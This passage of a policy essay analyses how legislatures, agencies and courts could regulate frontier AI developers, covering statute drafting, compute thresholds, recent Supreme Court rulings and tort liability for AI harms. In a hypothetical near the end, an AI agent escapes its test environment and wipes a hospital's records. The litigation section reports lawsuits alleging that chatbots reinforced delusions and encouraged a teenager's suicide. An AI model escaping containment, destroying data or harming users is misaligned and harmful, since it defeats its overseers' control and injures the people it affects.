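The record supports independent courts much more clearly than it supports letting judges overturn statutes. The studies of repression and democratic decline are about governments that jail or kill their opponents, or ignore the law. Such governments also control the police, so a judge they can't dismiss may be a victim's only protection within the country. When the threat is a company instead, the state is usually the only institution strong enough to restrain it, and taking away that power protects only the company.

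Part of the evidence on judicial independence also applies to AI. Job protections such as long terms and fixed salaries should help judges rule without fear, whether a prisoner is challenging a minister or someone injured by an AI system is suing its developer. Courts may even be more effective against companies than against governments. The officials who ignored *Brown* ran the schools and the local police, while a company that loses a damages suit has no police force, and a court can seize its bank accounts.

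Rosenberg's figures suggest that courts may struggle to do anything more ambitious than award damages. Southern schools desegregated once federal officials could withhold money and bring lawsuits, and a court that ordered a developer to make its models safe would likewise depend on others to run the tests and check the results. Chilton and Versteeg's work suggests that a constitutional right to protection from dangerous AI would be the kind governments most easily ignore, because it would belong to everyone rather than to a particular organisation.

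The evidence about abusive states applies fully when a government uses AI law against its own citizens. A licensing office could refuse to approve a model until it stopped criticising the president, or demand access to what people had asked it. The developer would be the party in court, but its users would have the most at stake. A legislature controlled by the president's allies might do nothing. Judges would then need the power to stop the officials and, if a statute had authorised their actions, to refuse to apply that statute.

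## Dividing the work between statute and agency

An agency can license developers only if a statute gives it that power, so the wording of the statute matters as much as later review by judges in preventing misuse. Legislators who want rules for frontier developers must decide which choices to make themselves and which to leave to agency officials.

### Why legislators give power away

Legislators delegate to an agency because it can learn things that they can't, but they hesitate because it may pursue different goals from theirs. Caputo (2025) describes both concerns in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a paper about whether people should let AI systems help govern AI. He cites David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) for the point that Congress often creates an agency because it can't follow developments in a field. An agency may also drift from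 its purpose because of internal pressures as well as capture.

Suppose a law must say how long developers test a model before release, and half of models need 40 days while the rest need 80. An agency's engineers can tell which models need longer testing, but legislators can't. Large errors do disproportionate harm, so the table measures harm as the square of the number of days by which the testing period is too long or too short.

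| Who sets the testing period | Periods for the two kinds of model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The statute, at 60 days for all | 60 and 60 days | 400 |
| An agency that cuts 5 days from what is needed | 35 and 75 days | 25 |
| An agency that cuts 25 days | 15 and 55 days | 625 |
| An agency that cuts 25 days, under a statutory minimum of 40 | 40 and 55 days | 312.5 |

The fixed period is always wrong by 20 days. An agency that knows the right period but sets it five days too short, perhaps because companies complain to it every week, does far better. If the agency sets it 25 days too short, the public is better off with the fixed statutory period. In general, suppose the right answer varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, which is 20 days here, and the agency's answer is off by b. The fixed rule then has an average squared error of σ² and the agency has one of b²,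 so delegation is worthwhile when b is smaller than σ.

The 40-day minimum improves on the fixed rule even when the agency is heavily biased towards industry. It stops the agency from cutting the shorter period to 15 days, and the public still benefits from the agency's knowledge of which models need longer.

Delegation becomes more valuable as a technology changes. If some models need 20 days in three years and others need 100, the fixed 60-day period is wrong by 40 days every time, a squared error of 1,600, and even the agency that cuts 25 days is a much better choice. Legislators could keep amending the statute instead, but each amendment would need 60 votes in the US Senate.

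This arithmetic applies only when everyone agrees on what the testing is for. If legislators disagree about how much danger the public should accept, there is no right number for the agency to know, and the arithmetic is no use in settling the disagreement.

### What the legislature should settle itself

One way to sort the choices is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all had the same data. If engineers disagree about whether a test detects a model's knowledge of nerve agents, they can run the test on models whose knowledge they have measured another way. But citizens may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a one-in-a-million chance of mass death. That second kind of dispute belongs to the body in which citizens have the most nearly equal say.

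Most provisions contain a choice of each kind, so the line between statute and agency usually runs through the middle of a provision:

| Provision | For the legislature | For the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies the law aims at, and why | The figures that identify them, within a stated range |
| Unacceptable risk | Which harms count, and how likely is too likely | How to estimate the likelihood |
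| Testing | The duty to test, and who besides the developer must see the results | Methods, and when to replace them |
| Incident reports | Which kinds of event, and whether the public may read the reports | The form, and the technical detail it asks for |
| Penalties | The maximum, and what makes a breach worse | The amount in each case, subject to appeal |
| Orders to halt a model | Whether the power exists, on what evidence and for how long | The order itself |

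The legislature should set the maximum penalty in the statute, for two reasons. First, without a statutory limit, officials could threaten to ruin a company over a late form and use the threat to get things the law never required. Second, if the maximum is too low, developers can pay the penalty and ignore the safety duty, and whether to allow that is a political decision.

Caputo draws a similar line when he considers what people might delegate to AI systems. He thinks AI systems could set the thresholds for when a company must evaluate its models, if their instructions were clear enough, but that people might choose to set critical risk thresholds themselves because of what those thresholds mean for human life.

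Legislators have a motive to leave more decisions to the agency than the table assigns to it. If a statute requires only that officials keep AI "safe", every member can claim credit for it, and the agency takes the blame when keeping AI safe means delaying a popular product. Waldron's argument gives such a statute little support, because citizens had an equal part in choosing their representatives, but those representatives did not decide what "safe" requires.

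### A fixed threshold and a moving one

The threshold that determines which developers a law covers is partly a political choice. SB 53 uses 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as the vetoed SB 1047. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above 10²⁶ operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of SB 1047's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

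A threshold based on training operations is under-inclusive because it leaves out models that the law was meant to reach. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also do better on many tasks when they get more computing time to answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

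A compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. Computing gets cheaper, so in a few years a modest company may be able to afford 10²⁶ operations for a model that is far from the frontier. SB 1047's $100 million cost condition was added later to prevent this.

An agency could update the number, but it would need to know whether to raise or lower it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 400% a year. On a cautious reading, that is a fourfold gain, so each year developers need only a quarter of the previous year's computing to reach the same level of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs triple in size every year.

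| Years after the law passes | Threshold that follows one level of capability | Fixed threshold | Threshold that follows the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

The legislature has to choose the threshold's purpose before the agency can work out the number. If the purpose is to cover every model that could do a certain kind of damage, a fixed threshold soon covers too little and the agency should lower it. If the purpose is to watch only the few companies at the frontier, a fixed threshold soon covers too much and the agency should raise it. After three years, two conscientious officials told only to "keep the threshold up to date" could set thresholds about 1,700 times apart.

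Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an excellent agency could make a compute threshold work by updating it. They note that anyone defining training compute has to decide whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data, and whether to count the repeated part twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also have to decide how to treat a model that goes on learning after its release, or one whose design an earlier, regulated model discovered. Companies would have reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and states might settle these questions differently, so that the same model was covered in one state and exempt in another.

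These objections count heavily against letting an agency change only the number, but less against letting it change what it measures. An agency could add the computing time a model takes in use to the formula, or designate a particular model after tests showed that it was dangerous. The EU AI Act allows something like this, since the European Commission can amend the Act's compute threshold and designate a model that falls below it. California's legislature kept the decision for itself and has a state department recommend changes each year. This keeps elected members responsible, but a small, cheap and dangerous model could be in use for most of a legislative session before they acted.

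### What the US Supreme Court allows

A federal statute that gave an agency such powers would have to survive several recent rulings. Until 2024, federal courts accepted the responsible agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), by a vote of six to two with one justice taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

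Suppose Congress requires developers to report "serious incidents", and an agency decides that these include near misses, in which a safeguard stopped a model at the last moment. Developers can afford very good lawyers to challenge that reading in court. Before 2024, the court would have asked whether the agency's reading was reasonable, but now it asks whether it is the best reading of the statute.

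Congress can avoid much of this by requiring reports of "serious incidents, as the agency defines them by regulation". According to the ruling, excerpted in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion. A court then checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned sensibly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) adds that courts must still give significant deference to agencies' findings of fact. Whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen is a question of fact, so an agency with good test results should keep much of its authority on the questions that matter most.

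An agency also can't claim very large powers under a vaguely worded statute. A 1977 statute lets the president "regulate" imports during certain emergencies. President Trump used it to impose a tariff of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the statute did not authorise any tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same conclusion.

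Both groups of justices would probably resist an official who built a licensing system for AI models out of general words in an older trade or emergency law. To meet that objection, a new AI statute should explicitly name any strong powers Congress wants an agency to have, such as halting a model, requiring a licence or ordering an outside audit. However, legislators can't name a remedy nobody has thought of yet.

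In theory, even a clearly worded statute can give an agency too much power, because the Constitution bars Congress from delegating its power to legislate. In practice, this limit is easy to satisfy. The statute must contain an "intelligible principle", meaning that it sets out the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

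The comment concerns a case that some lawyers had hoped would revive the doctrine. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022, and the statute sets no maximum. Six Supreme Court justices upheld the scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The statute requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, which the Court read as an upper limit as well as a lower one. It also describes the subsidised service as an "evolving" level that the FCC must revise as technology advances. The Court accepted this too, because the FCC could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used, and only for the groups that Congress had named.

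This is the most encouraging of the rulings for an AI statute. A duty to revise a compute threshold as technology changes looks much like a duty to revise the level of telephone service, provided that the statute specifies which dangers count and which companies the agency may regulate. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the Court left the lenient test alone because the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had already dealt with most of the majority's worries about delegation. If that is right, a drafter should worry more about whether the statute defines the agency's power clearly than about whether it grants too much.

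All of these rulings concern federal agencies. State law sets its own limits on state agencies such as New York's new AI office. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks, because the city's board of health had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected council.

### An agency that answers to the president

For ninety years, Congress could give an agency some independence from the White House by putting several commissioners in charge and letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners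 in this way. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. The Court classed all three as executive powers, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use them.

Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect the members of a commission that enforces rules from being removed without cause. That would include any commission that enforced rules against frontier AI developers. The same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the president had tried to remove. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one about her chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service instead reads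 it as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

The majority replies to people who regret this that independent agencies were never free of politics. It argues that agencies that escaped the president's control became more subservient to Congress, whereas voters can hold a president responsible for what his officials do. This argument has some merit and fits Waldron's concern with who chose the decision-makers, but few voters will choose a president based on his policy on incident reports.

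The ruling also makes delegation less attractive in the testing example. An agency that always cuts 25 days produces a loss of 625. If it instead cuts 5 days under one president and 45 under the next, the average cut is still 25 days, but the average loss rises to (25 + 2,025) ÷ 2, or 1,025. Congress therefore has more reason than before to write minimums into the statute.

Congress still has other tools, including Senate confirmation of officials, quorums (a minimum number of members who must be present) and votes that need more than a bare majority. The Congressional Research Service warns that these can make an agency slow or unable to act. In AI regulation, that would benefit developers who oppose the agency's rules. A president could dismiss enough members to break the quorum, which would stop enforcement without repealing anything.

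Congress can guard against agency paralysis by writing a strict default into the statute, such as a testing duty for every large developer, and requiring a supermajority vote of the agency to relax it. The default then stays in force if the agency fails to act. A bare majority could be enough to tighten the rule within limits Congress sets.

Congress might also separate testing from enforcement. The Court did not reject the idea that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the president's control. An institute that studied models, published its findings and advised Congress, but could not fine anyone, might qualify. Congress already has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. The institute couldn't force developers to give it access to their models, so the enforcement agency would have to obtain that access.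 A president could obstruct the tests through that agency but would find it harder to suppress the results.

Congress will find it hard to take back power it has delegated. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced his regulatory authority, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. A sunset clause avoids the veto because it ends a provision on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. But it also lets the law's opponents get their way by waiting for the provision to expire. Congress could set an expiry date for the power most open to abuse, such as the power to halt a model, and make the reporting duties permanent.

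### Staff, access and protection from capture

An agency with the right powers can still fail if it doesn't understand what developers tell it. Scherer worries that the few people who understand the newest systems earn more at the companies. Exempting technical posts from ordinary civil-service pay would partly address this, though an agency could not realistically match the companies' salaries. It can also offer short appointments to people who want to do public work for two or three years, but they may avoid offending a future employer. Temporarily banning them from working for a regulated developer after they leave would reduce that temptation but also put off some of the best candidates.

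Access to models is harder to arrange than staff pay. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to arise mostly during training, when they are also hardest to detect. An agency that receives a model a week before its release will learn about them late. The statute should therefore give inspectors access to models that a developer uses only internally, and protect any trade secrets the inspectors see.

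A legislature can effectively repeal a law, with little public notice, by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it. Fees paid by developers would be a steadier source of money than an annual grant, although an agency that depends on them may start to treat the companies as its customers. Setting the fee in the statute would prevent developers from bargaining over it.

Agencies usually involve citizens by inviting public comment on draft rules. Caputo values this because affected people know things that officials don't, and because taking part makes the result more legitimate. But final rules have tended to move towards what business commenters asked for. To counter this, an agency could pay independent experts to make arguments that nobody else has a commercial reason to make, and publish a log of its private meetings with companies.

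Courts can help here without knowing much about AI. As Caputo explains, judges who can't tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. If officials weakened a test after twenty meetings with one developer, they would have to defend the change on the record. This check works only if someone with an interest in a stricter rule can sue.

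The EU's work on frontier AI started with legal duties. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). Britain started with technical staff in a government taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also began as an AI Safety Institute, and developed within a standards agency of the Commerce Department. An office that enforces legal duties can fail because its staff can't judge what developers send, while a skilled institute without statutory powers can examine only what developers agree to show it.

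### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the threshold problem by applying the law to companies rather than individual models, for example to any company whose annual spending on AI research and development passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to do so. A spending test would have caught OpenAI in 2024 whether or not o1-mini passed 10²⁶ operations.

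The duties would change as well. A law about the company can require it to guard against an employee sabotaging a safety system or a spy stealing an unpublished training method. A law about models does little in these cases because no particular model is at fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this company-level approach with insurance and financial services, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm.

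Ball adds that "the model" may be becoming less useful as a legal unit, since developers already update their models' weights almost weekly and may soon have models that learn continuously. If rules applied to individual models, an agency would have to decide repeatedly whether an updated model counted as new.

A spending test could also miss some dangerous developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that cheaper training methods could undermine a compute threshold, but the same methods could let a small company build something dangerous without spending enough to be covered. They don't propose relying on company-based rules alone, so an agency could keep a reserve power to designate a small developer after a test or an incident. Coverage also depends on whether the law counts revenue or spending. A start-up with billions in investment and nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties under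 California's $500 million revenue test, while a test of research spending would cover it.

On balance, the company is a better starting point than the model for duties about security, reporting and internal oversight. Legislators can define the company in terms that will still make sense in ten years, and the agency has fewer numbers to revise.

### General principles that become specific

Once the law has identified the companies, it must specify what they have to do. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that requires developers to run a particular test in a particular way. Under a rule, companies know what is required of them, and officials can easily tell when someone has broken it. But a rule goes out of date, and a company can follow it exactly while ignoring the danger. A principle can be applied to new situations,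 but it costs more to enforce and leaves developers less certain of what they must do.

One proposal is to start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. The requirements would become more specific as people learned what works. The right level of detail would vary by requirement, and a few requirements could be rules from the start.

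Their recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are the ones best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
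- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge practices well even before they have much expertise. Under a principle, the company explains why its conduct is safe, and if the explanation is wrong, an official must be able to say why. That is hard for a new office, which is weakest in its early years. If a rule requires a test, a junior inspector can at least see that a developer skipped it.

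In the United States after *Loper Bright*, judges rather than the agency will decide what "safe" means if Congress enacts only the principle. The plan works if Congress also directs the agency to turn the principle into specific regulations and defines what kinds it may write. Congress could require the agency to review each principle every two years and explain publicly why it has or hasn't become a rule. Without that requirement, developers have a strong incentive to argue that the science is still too young to support specific rules.

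### Private certifiers and industry bodies

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes private certification. Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer could choose to join one, and that body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse its models. Scherer had proposed a similar bargain, with an agency doing the certifying. Ball prefers competing private bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works. He adds that a certifier could pass safety information between developers, which antitrust law can prevent them from sharing directly.

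Competition among certifiers is also the proposal's weak point, because developers who can choose their certifier may favor a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities while the banks that sold the securities paid their fees. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but any safeguard needs public officials who can tell a strict certifier from a lax one. The government would therefore still have to do much of the work of understanding the standards, even though it would not write them.

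The scheme also depends on how much developers expect to pay in lawsuits. If certification costs $5 million, a developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in damages for misuse will join, but one that expects to pay $1 million because courts seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do won't. And because the protection covers misuse by customers, lawyers will argue over whether it applies in each case where a model did something harmful that its user had partly asked for.

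Under self-regulation, one industry body would write rules for all its members. American stockbrokers work under such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, whose rules need a federal agency's approval. A similar body for AI would let the people who know the most about the technology write the standards, but the largest developers could write rules that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

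The Constitution limits this kind of arrangement, as *Consumers' Research* restated. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, because private companies may have interests opposed to those of the people they would govern. In 1940 it approved a version in which producers made recommendations that a government agency could accept, change or reject. The Court upheld the telephone fund for the same reason. A private company prepares the forecasts, but the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. Optional certification is probably easier to defend than compulsory rules from an industry body, since no developer has to join. Either way, the agency should be able to overrule the private body's standards. A statute that required agency approval but didn't provide the staff to examine the standards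 would meet the legal test, but the industry would still set the rules in practice.

### Building capacity before heavier rules

All of these arrangements rely on officials who understand frontier systems, so a cautious legislator might build that understanding first and postpone strict rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly support this approach. They consider reducing uncertainty about the risks to be arguably the main task of regulation for now, and they leave open how strict later requirements should be. An agency that regulates heavily before it can judge the results may require the wrong tests for years, and developers would spend money on them that could have gone to better tests.

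Officials learn about frontier models mainly by examining them, and without legal powers they see only what the companies choose to show them. Developers should therefore first be required to report incidents, describe their safety practices and admit inspectors. These duties are a small burden compared with a licence, and the agency can use what it learns to decide whether stronger rules are needed.

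Congress could write the stronger powers into law now and delay their start. Leaving them to a second statute would be riskier, because the industry would have another chance to block them. If the powers began only when the agency found that the danger had grown, a president who controlled the agency could prevent that finding. If they began on a fixed date, those who wanted to wait longer would have to win an ordinary vote in Congress to postpone it.

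## Deciding what to leave to lawsuits for damages

Congress may take years to impose even the lighter duties on frontier developers. In the meantime, people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer without an AI statute, under the general tort law that judges have developed case by case. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to rely on these suits, combine them with regulation or restrict them.

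### From complaint to precedent

Most of the suits make two kinds of claim. In a *negligence* claim, the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. For example, a developer would fail the test if it refused to pay $2 million for a filter that would have removed a 10% chance of a $50 million injury, because the expected loss was $5 million.

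In a *product liability* claim, the plaintiff argues that a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning. Under strict liability, the maker must pay for injuries from a defective product even if the maker was careful. For design defects, this rule resembles negligence in many states, because the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

A suit in an American court goes through up to six stages:

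1. *Complaint.* The plaintiff states what happened and which legal duties the company broke.
2. *Motion to dismiss.* The company argues that it would owe nothing even if every allegation were true. The judge decides this without hearing evidence.
3. *Discovery.* Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. For an AI developer, this can include chat logs, test results and internal warnings.
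4. *Summary judgment.* The judge ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for one of the sides.
5. *Trial.* A jury usually decides what happened, whether the company was at fault and how much it owes.
6. *Appeal.* Higher judges decide whether the trial court applied the law correctly, and often publish their reasons.

In a lawsuit for damages, only an appeals court's decision creates a rule that other courts must follow. A trial judge's opinion may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, a jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and a settlement produces no ruling. Companies do watch verdicts, though, and a large one can change how the whole industry behaves.

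### The suits so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got through the second stage. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that she later told Congress hers was the first such suit against an AI company in the United States.

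In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims about design and warnings go ahead. Strict liability applies only to a "product", and the judge treated the chatbot as one for claims about how the app worked, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge had not yet heard any evidence, and lawyers disagree about whether the ruling decided that a chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the court as having treated the chatbot as a product. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) adds that a claim against a company further up the supply chain also survived, which matters for developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

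Garcia never got a final ruling. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public when Duffy (2026) reported the agreement in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. By October Character.AI was bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

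In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists claims of negligence, strict liability, wrongful death and unfair competition. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company answered that Adam had broken its terms of service, had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had told it that people around him ignored his requests for help.

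In February 2026 a California court put *Raine* and eleven similar cases under one judge. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, five involving deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

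Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

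Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). This dispute may matter more for catastrophic risk than the suicide cases, because a developer could make the same argument if a terrorist used its model to design a weapon.

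None of these suits appears to have produced a jury verdict or an appellate ruling by the end of November 2026. So far they have established, in one trial court, that a plaintiff who challenges a chatbot's design may reach discovery. They may have changed the companies' conduct more than the law. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors. But companies can reverse such changes, and Thubron notes that OpenAI relaxed some related restrictions on mental-health conversations within a month.

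### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when a society should control a danger through lawsuits and when it should use regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which he published as a journal article the next year, identified four things that decide the question:

- *Knowledge.* If companies understand a danger and its remedies better than officials do, liability works well because each company chooses its own precautions. If officials know more, they should set the rules.
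- *Ability to pay.* A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
- *Chance of a suit.* A company that expects to escape suits for some of the harm it causes also has too little reason to be careful.
- *Administrative costs.* Liability uses up lawyers' fees, litigants' time and the running costs of courts, but mostly after something has gone wrong. A regulator has to supervise every company all the time, including those that never hurt anyone.

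Shavell thought that governments had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving typical accidents to lawsuits and regulating major hazards to health and the environment.

The four conditions lead to different conclusions for different AI harms. When a chatbot harms a user, its developer has the conversation logs, knows how the safeguards work and can usually afford the damages. Victims can identify the company, but they may fail to prove causation. John Wihbey, a media scholar quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, says that proving it is "not that easy". In New York, a victim who suffered only financial or emotional harm might also have no claim, because a court ruled in a gambling case described by Mondaq that the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

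Liability is a much weaker safeguard against catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage, and survivors might not be able to tell whose model was involved. Developers know their own models best, but intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to steal or misuse those models. If nobody understands the danger yet, neither liability nor regulation can rely on good information.

### A catastrophe that a company can't pay for

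Suppose a developer's model creates a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The developer could pay at most $500 billion, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning their suit. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would remove the risk.

The expected harm is 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion a year, so to society the precaution is worth twice its cost. The company's expected liability is only 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $250 million a year, so it would save $750 million a year by skipping the precaution. In general, expected liability is the yearly risk, times the chance that a suit succeeds, times the smaller of the harm and what the company can pay.

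Changing one figure at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Expected harm a year | Expected liability a year | Worth it for society? | Worth it for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $250 million | Yes | No |
| Suits always succeed | $2 billion | $500 million | Yes | No |
| The company can pay $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Breaks even |
| The yearly risk is 0.5% | $10 billion | $1.25 billion | Yes | Yes |
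| The disaster would cost $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million | No | No |
| The precaution costs $200 million | $2 billion | $250 million | Yes | Yes |

Making suits easier to win isn't enough here, because even if victims always won, the company couldn't pay for all the damage. Its limited wealth is the larger problem, and it also distorts which precautions the company prefers. A measure that reduced the damage from $2 trillion to $600 billion would save society an expected $1.4 billion a year (0.001 × $1.4 trillion). It would save the company nothing, because the company would lose its whole $500 billion either way.

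A disaster might also ruin the company without any lawsuit, because customers would leave and investors would sell. If so, the company's expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million a year, which is still only half the cost of the precaution. Directors may care about the deaths regardless of the company's losses, but a legislature shouldn't have to count on that.

A regulation requiring the precaution would work no matter how much the company could pay. But officials would need to know that the precaution existed. If they instead required a $3 billion precaution that removed the same risk, society would lose $1 billion a year.

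Shavell modelled the trade-off between regulation and liability in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Regulators make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and liability falls short because some companies can't pay or are never sued, so using both is often best. Regulation sets a minimum standard for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits gives a company that knows its AI model is unusually dangerous a reason to do more. The minimum can then be lower than it would have to be without lawsuits, which helps an agency that doesn't yet trust its tests.

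Legislators can also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would charge careless companies more, and victims could collect from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. Insurance would help most with harms of the size that Character.AI's plaintiffs alleged, but no insurer could pay a $2 trillion claim.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, usually punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would let juries award them even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless, when a smaller accident shows that it had also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. He would also apply strict liability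 to dangerous AI development and require insurance.

In the example above, the company can't pay for $1.5 trillion of the harm, which is an expected $1.5 billion a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also causes ten smaller accidents a year, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment and wiping a hospital's records. Each does $5 million of damage and leads to a successful suit. Under Weil's proposal, juries could add $150 million in punitive damages to each award. With $50 million in ordinary compensation and the original $250 million, the company would expect to pay $1.8 billion a year, so taking the $1 billion precaution would save it money.

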